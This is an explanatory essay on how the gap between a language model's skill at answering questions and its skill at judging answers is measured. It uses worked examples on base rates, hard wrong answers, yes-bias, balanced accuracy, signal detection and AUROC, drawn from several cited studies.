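# Confounds in comparing how well language models generate and judge answers

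## How a model is scored as a solver and as a judge

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer a question, and it can also judge whether an answer it is shown is right. Researchers test models on both tasks and often want to know which one a given model does better. They usually subtract the answering score from the judging score. Names for the result include "generation-verification gap" and "generator-discriminator gap". *Measured gap* is a more cautious name, because the number depends on how the researchers built the two tests as well as on the model.

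Random guessing scores about 50% on a yes-or-no test of judging, but close to zero on a test that asks for the capital of a country without giving options. This difference causes much of the trouble with subtracting one score from the other.

### One question, from start to finish

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses the example question "What is the capital of France?" The experimenter sends the question to the model, which in this role is the generator (or solver). The model writes "Paris", perhaps after some lines of reasoning. A grader, which may be a short program or another language model, compares that answer with the reference answer and marks it correct. The model's generation accuracy is the share of test questions it gets right.

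The same model then acts as the judge (also called the verifier, validator or discriminator). It receives the question and one or more candidate answers, but not the answer key. In a binary verdict task, it sees one candidate, as in "Is Paris the capital of France?", and replies yes or no. The experimenter must also ask about wrong candidates such as London, because otherwise a judge that always replied yes would get full marks. In a selection task, the judge sees or scores several candidates, such as Paris, London, Lyon and Marseille, and picks one.

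Some researchers take the candidate answers from the options of a multiple-choice exam, and others use answers that models wrote. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used model-written answers, with 15 models and about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model wrote 64 answers to every question. A program that compares mathematical expressions marked the answers, and a language model checked for correct answers that the program had missed. From each batch of 64, the researchers drew eight candidates, four right and four wrong where possible, and every model then judged answers from all 15. So a model that solves nine problems in ten may still judge a set of answers in which nearly half are wrong. The researchers' sampling, which was sensible, set that proportion independently of how well the models judge.

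### The counts behind the scores

Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about France. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| Grader's mark | Answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 60 |
| Incorrect | 40 |

The model gets 60 of 100 answers right, so its generation accuracy is 60%. The experimenter then shows the model the same 100 answers one at a time and asks it to mark each one correct or incorrect.

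| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Incorrect candidates | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The base rate is the share of candidates that are correct, here 60/100. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts: 54/60, or 90%. The true negative rate, TNR, is the share of incorrect candidates that it rejects: 24/40, or 60%. Plain accuracy counts all the right verdicts together, (54 + 24)/100 = 78%, which is the same as

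accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR.

Balanced accuracy averages the two rates without weighting them by the base rate, which gives (90% + 60%)/2 = 75%. The measured gap is therefore +18 points with plain accuracy and +15 with balanced accuracy.

The reason for preferring the balanced version becomes clear with a judge that accepts everything.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
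|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Incorrect candidates | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A judge that accepts every candidate has a plain accuracy of 60% here, because 60% of the candidates are correct. Its balanced accuracy is 50% at any base rate, which is why Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs that human experts marked step by step, reports it for the same reason. It also reports a harsher score, the harmonic mean 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), which is 72% for the judge in the second table and zero for the judge that accepts everything.

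### Why anyone wants to know

A judge can be used to select among samples. A model writes many answers to a question, the judge rejects those it labels wrong, and the user gets one of the rest. In the second table, the judge accepts 70 answers, of which 54 are correct, so the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 77%.

The share of correct answers among the accepted ones exceeds the base rate exactly when TPR is greater than 1 − TNR, that is, when balanced accuracy is above 50%. The judging score does not have to exceed the generation score. However, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a judge can score well across a whole test merely by telling hard questions from easy ones. Such a judge might accept every answer to the easy questions and reject every answer to the hard ones, which would make it useless for choosing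 between two answers to the same question.

Self-improvement also trains the model on the answers it accepted as judge. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, say the hope behind such methods comes from the intuition that verification is easier than generation. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the same asymmetry as the reason a model can learn without outside supervision.

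Developers train models partly on human ratings of what the models write, which stops working once people can no longer tell good work from bad. A common proposal is to have AI systems help with the rating. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the Saunders paper, calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle and applies it to AI alignment research itself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he made the narrower claim that it is true "for a lot of tasks that we care about", which is much easier to defend. Even so, a person who relies on an AI judge needs that judge to be good at the specific task, and a general principle can't establish that it is.

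### Why judging ought to be easier

Many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and a website that took a team of engineers years to build but that any visitor can see is working. Similarly, people often recognise a name on a list that they could not have recalled. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be larger in language models, because judging an answer requires only a choice between two words, while producing one requires a sequence of words, any of which could be wrong.

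Complexity theory has a more formal version of the contrast between producing an answer and checking one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it. Saunders and colleagues liken the difference between writing a good answer and spotting a bad one to the difference between P and NP, but warn that the gap depends on the problem. A hash function, which scrambles data into a short code, illustrates both extremes. Checking a claimed hash means computing it again, so it saves no work. Finding an input that produces a given hash is extremely hard, but checking a proposed input is easy.

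Reasoning problems are similar if one thinks of a solution as a series of deductions from the premises to the conclusion. The generator has to find the deductions, while the judge only has to check that each one it is given is valid.

None of this settles the matter for a language model. The theory of P and NP concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, in the worst case, for the best possible algorithm. A test of a language model has a fixed set of questions, and the "algorithm" is whatever the network happened to learn. The theory also assumes a solution that a checker can test against the problem, as a filled sudoku grid can be tested against the rules. The word "Paris" is not like that: nothing in the question or the answer lets a judge work out that it is right. The judge has to know. (With the answer key in hand the check is trivial, as Wei says of competition mathematics, but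 these experiments withhold the key.)

The number of right answers also matters. When a question has exactly one, a perfect solver is also a perfect judge, because it can produce the answer and compare, but a perfect judge with no other skill would have to try candidates until one passed. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then show that judging can be harder than solving when many answers are right. For example, it is easy to produce two networks that differ in structure by drawing one with three links and one with four. Deciding whether two arbitrary large networks differ is much harder, and no known method is fast in every case. Wei gives more everyday examples: checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking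 someone else's answer.

Intuitions about human experts also apply poorly to language models. A person who can write a competent legal brief can nearly always tell a competent brief from a bad one, because people mostly learn to understand such things before they can produce them. Language models learn by reproducing expert text directly. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) propose that models can therefore produce things they do not understand. Training results also suggest that a model can improve at one skill without improving at the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only on writing solutions gained little as judges, and some got worse.

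Published results disagree on whether models are better at judging answers than at writing them. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mark their own olympiad proofs, and found that the models marked steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found no reliable difference in 54 of 56 tests. Chandak and colleagues report that their smaller models did worse at checking answers than at writing them.

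### Where an artifact can enter

These studies used different models and made different choices at almost every step of the procedure. Any of the choices below can create an artifact, a part of the measured gap that comes from the choice and not from the model's ability. They are easiest to see with the question about France.

- The wrong candidates may be easy or hard to reject. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is a much easier candidate to turn down than "London".
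- The base rate may favour a judge with a yes-bias, a tendency to accept candidates whether or not they are correct.
- A list of options allows lucky guesses, and the options may contain clues that a generator never sees.
- The order of the options, their letters or the wording of the prompt can move the verdict.
- The model may be judging its own "London" or another model's, and it may treat the two differently.
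- In experiments where a model revises its answers, the experimenter may use an oracle label, the true correctness of the answer, to decide when the revising stops. No such label exists in real use.
- A judge may ignore the candidate at first, answer the question afresh and compare. A generator may check its draft before handing it in. Either way the experimenter is no longer measuring two separate skills.
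- The question, or its answer, may have been in the training data (contamination), and that need not help both jobs equally.
- The grader makes mistakes. If it marks "Paris, France" wrong, generation accuracy falls, and a judge that correctly accepts the same answer loses a point too.

A measured gap between a model's solving and judging scores is good evidence of a real difference in ability if it keeps the same direction when the experimenter changes things unrelated to the model's ability. Four such changes are replacing easy wrong candidates with harder ones, using another scoring scale, asking the model to select an answer instead of giving binary verdicts, and using answers by a different author. Few published gaps have been tested with all four.

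The choice of scoring scale alone can substantially change the measured gap between judging and generation. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its balanced accuracy as a judge is therefore 84%, which is 34 points above its generation accuracy. But a judge that always gives the same verdict gets 50%, so the researchers define a corrected judging score that subtracts 50 points. The corrected score is 34, which puts judging 16 points below generation. This negative gap is the easiest to dismiss, because even a flawless judge could score only 50 on that scale, while generation accuracy runs to 100. Stretching the corrected score to the same range gives 68, which is 18 points above generation.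 Judging is therefore probably ahead here, but the same replies give a lead of either 18 or 34 points, depending on the scale.

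## How hard the wrong answers are to reject

A judge's true negative rate depends on which wrong answers it sees. Davidson and colleagues define their judging score using an average over a set of wrong candidates, which the experimenter has to choose. When the right answer is "Paris", a judge can reject their example "Banana" because it isn't a city, but rejecting "London" takes some geography. Rejecting "Lyon" probably takes more, since a model can't tell Lyon from Paris just by associating both with France.

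When the wrong candidates come from several sources, the TNR on the whole test is a weighted average:

TNR = w₁ × TNR₁ + w₂ × TNR₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of the wrong candidates that come from source 1, and TNR₁ is the share of those candidates that the judge rejects. The experimenter alone sets the weights, which add up to 1.

### A gap that changes sign

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. As a judge, it accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 90% of easy wrong answers and rejects 30% of hard ones. (These numbers are invented.)

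| Wrong candidates | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 90% | 90% | 90% | +20 |
| Half easy, half hard | 90% | 60% | 75% | +5 |
| All hard | 90% | 30% | 60% | −10 |

If h is the share of wrong candidates that are hard, balanced accuracy is 90 − 30h, which equals the generation accuracy when h is two thirds. By choosing h, an experimenter could therefore report any gap from +20 to −10 for the same model. Stretching the judging score so that a constant verdict earns zero, as with the basketball scores, doesn't remove the problem. The stretched score is 80 when no wrong candidates are hard and 20 when all are, so the gap runs from +10 to −50 and is zero when one wrong candidate in six is hard.

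Real models behave much like this. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on 1,929 trivia questions. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers for each question: a hard one (plausible and in the right category), an easy one (on topic but clearly wrong) and an unrelated one from another domain. Gemma judged these answers as well as its own earlier ones, which the prompt attributed to an unnamed "candidate". It accepted at least 97% of correct answers in every condition, and the last column below assumes a TPR of exactly 97%.

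| Wrong candidates | Share Gemma accepted | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Easy | 11% | 89% | 93% |
| Hard | 31% | 69% | 83% |
| Gemma's own errors | 59% | 41% | 69% |

Gemma answered 75.5% of questions correctly on the larger set of 7,227 from which these came. Its judging accuracy is therefore about 22 points higher than its generation accuracy when the wrong answers are unrelated to the question, and about 6 points lower when they are wrong answers Gemma itself generated.

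The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because Gemma's own errors exist only for questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to all the questions, including the many that Gemma could answer. A plausible wrong answer is easier to reject when you know the right one. So the jump from 31% to 59% combines the effects of harder questions and more tempting answers, and perhaps of Gemma's tendency to accept its own answers. Comparing only the three kinds of answer that GPT-4o wrote is cleaner, because they all use the same questions. The measured gap still falls by about 14 points among those three.

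### Where the wrong answers come from

The easiest way to produce a wrong answer is to take the right answer to a different question. *The Generative AI Paradox* used this method to make easy-to-reject wrong answers for two tasks, summarising a news article and continuing a conversation about a document, by pairing the correct response with a correct response to some other document. GPT-4 chose the right news summary 100% of the time, which shows little more than that it could tell what the article was about. Random wrong answers are harder to reject if they are drawn from a narrower set. For a question about a capital city, a random capital such as London is harder to reject than a random answer from the whole trivia set, such as Banana.

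An experimenter can also make a wrong answer by damaging a correct one, and then knows exactly what is wrong and where. How hard the result is to reject depends on the kind of damage. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested three kinds on chains of reasoning, and models caught 70–94% of contradictions, 50–88% of fabricated statements and only 30–68% of omitted premises. A judge can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but when a premise is missing, every remaining sentence may look fine. Inserting contradictions will therefore make models look like much better judges than deleting premises will.

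A different risk with very small edits is that the edited answer may still be right. Hard negatives that a model writes from scratch carry the same risk. Kumaran and colleagues put the accuracy of their supposedly wrong answers at 0 to 8%, depending on the condition, so a few were probably acceptable. A judge that accepts one of these is marked wrong even though its judgment is correct.

People who write multiple-choice exams usually base the wrong answers on mistakes that students make, such as adding two probabilities instead of multiplying them. A wrong answer that is hard for students to reject may be easy for a language model to reject, and vice versa.

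A single test can combine several of these sources. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a test for tools that look for invented citations in scientific papers. It has 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are genuine. To get the false ones, the researchers changed fields of real entries (for example, by swapping the author lists of two papers), had language models invent references, wrote entries by hand to get past particular detection strategies, and gathered false citations from published papers. They chose to include roughly equal numbers of each type of error. The simplest tool in their comparison did little more than check whether an entry's DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication online) leads anywhere, and it caught 22% of the false entries in one of the public test sets. It would have caught a larger share if the researchers had given more of the false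 entries invented DOIs.

Comparing the four methods requires care because the researchers used language models mainly for errors that need a coherent invention, such as a plausible but nonexistent paper. A difference between methods may therefore partly reflect the type of error. The label "adversarial" also describes only the intention of the person who wrote the entry, so the experimenter has to measure how hard it is for a given judge. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction for their three difficulty tiers, which rank the effort a human checker would need, not the difficulty for a model.

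In the same benchmark, false citations from real papers usually have several defects at once, while edited entries rarely do, so a test made only of edits gives the judge fewer chances to notice a problem than it would have in practice. Which tool judged best also depended on how the benchmark scored entries that describe a real work inaccurately, for instance by naming the wrong conference. People disagree about whether these are hallucinated citations.

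### An early use of hard negatives

*The Generative AI Paradox* used wrong answers at three levels of difficulty for its summaries and conversations, each made by a different method. The easy ones were the borrowed responses described above. For the moderately hard ones, the researchers replaced up to two names or other entities in the correct answer with random ones from the training data. For the hard ones, they changed the source document, swapping up to two entities for others of the same type from that document, and had GPT-4 write a response to the altered version. The response was fluent, on topic and faithful to the altered document, which made it subtly false about the original.

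GPT-4's accuracy on the news summaries fell from 100% with easy negatives to 19% with hard ones, while human accuracy stayed high. The researchers took this as evidence that the model's understanding was brittle. For the two tasks with constructed negatives, they used the hard ones in their overall comparison of GPT-4 with people.

GPT-4's score of 19% is worse than random guessing among five or fewer candidates, which suggests that it favored the wrong summary. A plausible reason is that GPT-4 had written the wrong summary, while a person had written the right one. In the same study, human raters often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, partly for their length and style. So the hard negatives may have tested whether GPT-4 would choose accuracy over polish, or over its own writing style, as well as whether it could spot a swapped name. An experimenter could separate these effects by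 having GPT-4 write the correct summary too.

The image experiments in that study avoid this problem because one image generator, Midjourney, made both images. The model had to choose which of two images matched a caption. When the wrong image came from a different caption, every model scored between 99% and 100%. When it came from the same caption but contained a mistake, scores fell to between 46% and 76%, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 86–100% on these hard pairs. The human scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers kept only the wrong images on which three human raters agreed, which removes the cases people find confusing.

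These results are for models from 2023, so the percentages are of historical interest. The evidence for the paradox also went beyond these negatives. In 10 of the study's 13 language tasks, at least one of the two models did better than people at generating answers and worse at choosing them. But on the summaries, the comparison between GPT-4 and people depended heavily on which negatives the researchers picked.

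### Errors by weak and strong models

An AI judge in practical use will mostly see answers written by AI models, so the wrong answers that matter most are the mistakes those models naturally make. Zhou and colleagues have the most thorough evidence on how much these mistakes vary, because each of their 15 models judged answers from all 15. Fourteen of the models had openly available weights and ranged from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training). The other was GPT-4o. The questions came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics (2,347 problems), one of college-level exam questions (1,196), and three in reasoning (901). Each model answered every question 64 times, so there were about 4.3 million answers to draw candidates from.

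When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones. With the same prompt, it rejected 17% of the wrong answers by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. TPR varied far less across generators, staying mostly above 70% and rising somewhat when the generator was stronger.

In the terms of the worked example, a 51-point fall in TNR lowers balanced accuracy by about 25 points, minus half of any gain in TPR. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy on those answers could not exceed 58.5%. To be of any use as a filter, it would have to accept more than 83% of the correct ones. The two models are related, which might explain some of the fall, but nearly all the judges show the same trend in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

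One problem in the study shows the kind of error a strong model can make. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick odd primes (25 in 36), which gives 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the one it had just said gives an odd sum, and got 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out the right answer and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36, and its later steps were all consistent with that omission. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with each of GPT-4o's steps and accepted the solution, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when judging Llama's.

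To see whether this was typical, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or fact, and solutions that stopped without a final answer. These errors were less common in answers from more capable generators. This supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because GPT-4.1-mini is itself a judge and may be worse at finding slips in well-written solutions.

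Other studies have found the same basic pattern. Saunders and colleagues had earlier found that stronger models' answers are harder to critique, and Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all had the least trouble with errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their mathematics test with a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with two quite different judging prompts, TNR still declined each time.

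On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. The smaller model made more mistakes, but GPT-4o could catch more of them. This complicates the measured gap when a developer compares an old model with its successor and each judges its own answers, because both the judge and the answers change. The successor may be a better judge and still get a lower true negative rate (TNR) if its wrong answers are harder to reject.

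### Matching the questions

The fall from 68% to 17% could be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than the quality of the wrong answers. On this account, weak models get easy questions wrong, and a judge can reject those answers because it knows the right ones. Strong models mostly fail on hard questions, which the judge can't answer either.

Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by matching the questions, in the following steps.

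1. To measure TNR, they kept only the questions on which every one of the 15 generators had produced at least one wrong answer in its 64 attempts. To measure TPR, they separately kept the questions on which every generator had produced at least one correct answer.
2. For each remaining question, they drew one answer of the required kind at random from each generator's set of eight candidates. Without this step, a weak generator might contribute four wrong answers to a question where a strong one contributed a single wrong answer, and the two TNRs would weight the questions differently.
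3. They repeated the random draw eight times and averaged the results, so that one lucky or unlucky draw would not decide the matter.

Every generator's TNR is then calculated on the same questions, each counted once. TNR falls from 68% to 17% in this matched comparison, so the sceptic's explanation can't account for the fall.

The drawback of the filters is that they don't discard questions at random. The TNR filter removes any question that even one model reliably gets right. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on a question has a 96% chance of at least one failure in 64 attempts, so it probably won't cause the question to be removed. At a success rate of 99%, the chance of a failure is only 47%. The filter therefore removes the easiest questions, along with the weak models' mistakes on them. The TPR filter removes questions that some weak model never solved, so the TPR provides little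 evidence about whether judges recognise correct answers to the hardest problems. Because the two rates come from different sets of questions, averaging them does not give the balanced accuracy on any single test.

Even after matching, the generators can differ in how many wrong answers they gave to a question. Llama-3.1-8B may have been wrong 50 times out of 64 and Qwen3-32B only once. That one answer then represents Qwen3-32B, and if the grader marked it wrong by mistake, the judge is penalised for accepting a correct answer. The researchers rechecked rejected mathematics answers with several other programs and two language models, which must have removed many such cases. It would be useful to know how the TNR would change if matching required, say, five wrong answers from every generator instead of one.

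A statistical model can partly separate how permissive a judge is from how hard the wrong answers are to reject. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, every judge rated the same wrong answers from six generators, and a regression estimated each judge's permissiveness and the difficulty of rejecting each generator's errors.

### Hard questions and the judge's own ability

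Question difficulty has a separate effect, mainly on how often judges accept correct answers. Zhou and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across all 15 generators. Judges accepted more of the correct answers on easier questions. The share of wrong answers they rejected (TNR) showed no consistent trend, except in two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, which rejected more wrong answers on easier questions.

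The likely reason is that judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are given. In one problem, two people each have a bag of balls in the same five colours. One ball moves from the first bag to the second, then a ball drawn at random from the second bag moves back, and the question asks for the probability that the bags end up the same. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On the hard questions, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. An experimenter who uses easy questions and a weak generator will therefore measure a high TPR and a high TNR for the judge, for two mostly separate reasons.

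If judges rely on their own solutions, better solvers should be better judges. Across all questions, balanced accuracy does rise almost linearly with the judge's generation accuracy, though the fit is slightly looser in reasoning than in the other two subjects. This near-linear relationship no longer holds when the questions are separated by difficulty.

| Average share of correct answers on the question | How the judge's balanced accuracy relates to its own solving ability |
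|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Levels off at about 65% in mathematics; flat in the other subjects |
| 40–50% (medium) | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rises steadily at first, then steeply once the judge solves about 90% of such questions |

On hard reasoning questions, judges did worse than chance, and stronger solvers judged no better than weaker ones. On easy questions, models that solved almost everything still differed widely as judges, so being able to solve an easy problem is evidently not enough to judge answers to it well. On the problem with the six primes, for example, Qwen2.5-72B could find the missing case itself but still accepted a tidy solution that left it out.

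## Base rates and judges that say yes too often

A judge's plain accuracy also depends on how many of the candidates are wrong. With b for the base rate, the formula from the worked example is

accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × TNR.

Plain accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the two rates, and the weights don't depend on the judge. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for models that judge whether a software agent has finished its task, with b as the agent's success rate.

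### The judge that always says yes

When a model judges one of its own answers to each question, b is its generation accuracy. A judge that accepts every answer also scores b, so the measured gap is zero. That zero doesn't show that the model judges as well as it solves. The judge's score also rises with the generator's accuracy, even though the judge never tells right answers from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 90% of the time, so someone who blindly accepts its answers is also right 90% of the time.

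Subtracting b from the formula gives the measured gap for any judge of its own answers:

gap = (1 − b) × TNR − b × (1 − TPR).

The gap between judging accuracy and generation accuracy is the share of candidates that are wrong and rejected, minus the share that are right and rejected. For example, a judge might accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones (a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%). The gap is then +46 points if the model solves 30% of the questions and −2 points if it solves 90%, with the sign changing at 87.5%. So a model that gets better at solving questions but stays the same as a judge will seem to lose its advantage at judging.

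In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have scored almost as well. The researchers also calculated whether using each judge to measure another model's accuracy would save human labour, given that people must first check some answers to find the judge's error rates. Using Claude Sonnet 5 to judge GPT-5.5 would take four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers directly. Using a judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs of models.

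When the generator is weak, a judge can get high accuracy by rejecting everything. Andrade and colleagues tested judges on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated desktop computer, where the agent succeeded 22% of the time. One version of their judge was 68% accurate, 10 points worse than always answering "failure". Yet it accepted 97% of the successes and rejected 60% of the failures, so it could clearly tell successes from failures.

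### Sensitivity and threshold

Two judges can be equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still differ in how readily they accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates these two things. It assumes that each candidate gives the judge some amount of evidence of being correct, and that the judge accepts when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct candidates tend to give more evidence than incorrect ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the distributions. (Medical statisticians use the same word for the true positive rate, which is something else.)

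If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, the two quantities can be calculated from the judge's verdicts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where FPR is the false positive rate, 1 − TNR:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. The sensitivity is d′, and the criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two distributions. A judge that accepts readily has a negative c.

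The judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% has a d′ of 1.81 and a c of −0.38. A stricter judge, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, has the same d′ but a c of +0.38. If 90% of the candidates are correct, the lenient judge has a plain accuracy of 88% and the strict one 72%. If 30% are correct, the strict judge is more accurate, at 84% to 76%. An experimenter who saw only one of these results might conclude that one model is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, when the two differ only in how readily they accept an answer.

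Changing the prompt can move the criterion a long way. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told what share of a set of texts was written by AI, then asked whether each text was. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average across 72 comparisons, while d′ changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. For a judge with a d′ of 1.81, a shift of that size centred on the midpoint would raise the TPR from 62% to 93% and the FPR from 7% to 38%. The criterion didn't move in 24 of the comparisons, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever share it was told. Even so, a model's yes-bias evidently varies with the prompt, so an experimenter can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

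The assumption of equal widths is harder to defend. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) ran 168,000 trials in which three models had to tell correct facts from incorrect ones. If the two bell curves had equal widths, plotting z(TPR) against z(FPR) would give a line with a slope of 1. The slopes for models trained to follow instructions were 0.52 to 0.63, compared with about 0.80 for human recognition memory. With slopes this far below 1, a d′ calculated from one pair of rates will change somewhat when the threshold moves.

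### Measuring a judge without choosing a threshold

Some judges give each candidate a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the word "correct". The experimenter can then try every possible threshold for accepting a candidate. Lowering the threshold makes the judge accept more correct and incorrect candidates, so the TPR and the FPR rise together. Plotting the TPR against the FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the judge rejects everything to the point where it accepts everything. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

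The area under this curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct candidates get scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two incorrect ones get 0.80 and 0.55. The correct candidate scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a correct candidate with an incorrect one, so the AUROC is 83%. A threshold of 0.5 would accept all five candidates, and the judge would seem unable to tell correct from incorrect. A threshold of 0.85 would accept two correct candidates and no incorrect ones. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores.

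AUROC is a good measure of what a judge could do, but someone still has to choose a threshold before using the judge. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that choosing it properly takes labelled examples separate from those used to evaluate the judge. Many judges also give only a verdict, without a usable score. And when AUROC is calculated across a whole test, a judge can still raise its result by detecting which questions are easy. Comparing only candidate answers to the same question would avoid that.

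### What each correction gets wrong

When only verdicts are available, researchers can use several metrics to keep a constant answer from scoring well. The most familiar is balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR. Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1 or TPR − FPR, contains the same information, but a constant verdict scores 0 instead of 50%. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) double the balanced accuracy and subtract 100, which gives J in percentage points. Davidson and colleagues subtract the accuracy of the best constant verdict from the judge's accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) report the lower of the judge's accuracies on the two kinds of question.

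The table applies these to five invented judges when 90% of the candidates are correct. The lenient, strict and very lenient judges have the same d′. Scores are in percentage points.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | J | Minus best constant | Lower of TPR and TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 70 | 88 | 80 | 60 | −2 | 70 |
| Strict | 70 | 90 | 72 | 80 | 60 | −18 | 70 |
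| Very lenient | 99 | 30 | 92 | 64.5 | 29 | +2 | 30 |
| Always yes | 100 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −40 | 50 |

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the base rate, but not the effect of the threshold. The very lenient judge scores more than 15 points lower than the lenient one, although both have the same sensitivity. Balanced accuracy also becomes noisy when either correct or incorrect candidates are rare. If a model answers 190 of 200 questions correctly, its TNR as a judge of its own answers is computed from only ten candidates, and changing one of those ten verdicts moves its balanced accuracy by 5 points.

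J has both of these problems too, but it has a useful interpretation. Collot and colleagues show that using a judge to compare two generators multiplies the true difference between them by J. Say one generator is right 80% of the time and another 60%. The lenient judge accepts 78% of the answers from the first and 66% from the second, so it reports a difference of 12 points instead of 20. It also overestimates generators whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns about this kind of bias and notes that a judge that always says "correct" would report an accuracy of 100% for any generator.

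Yin and colleagues' version counts a missing verdict against the judge, so a negative score may mean that the judge crashed rather than that it preferred wrong answers.

Whether the judge with the higher balanced accuracy is the better one depends on what it is for. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B found 47 and raised 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, about 90% to 85%, though a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 92%. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. The researchers prefer A because they want to compare how often different models commit violations, and A preserves more of the difference. Someone who had to read every flagged response might reasonably prefer B.

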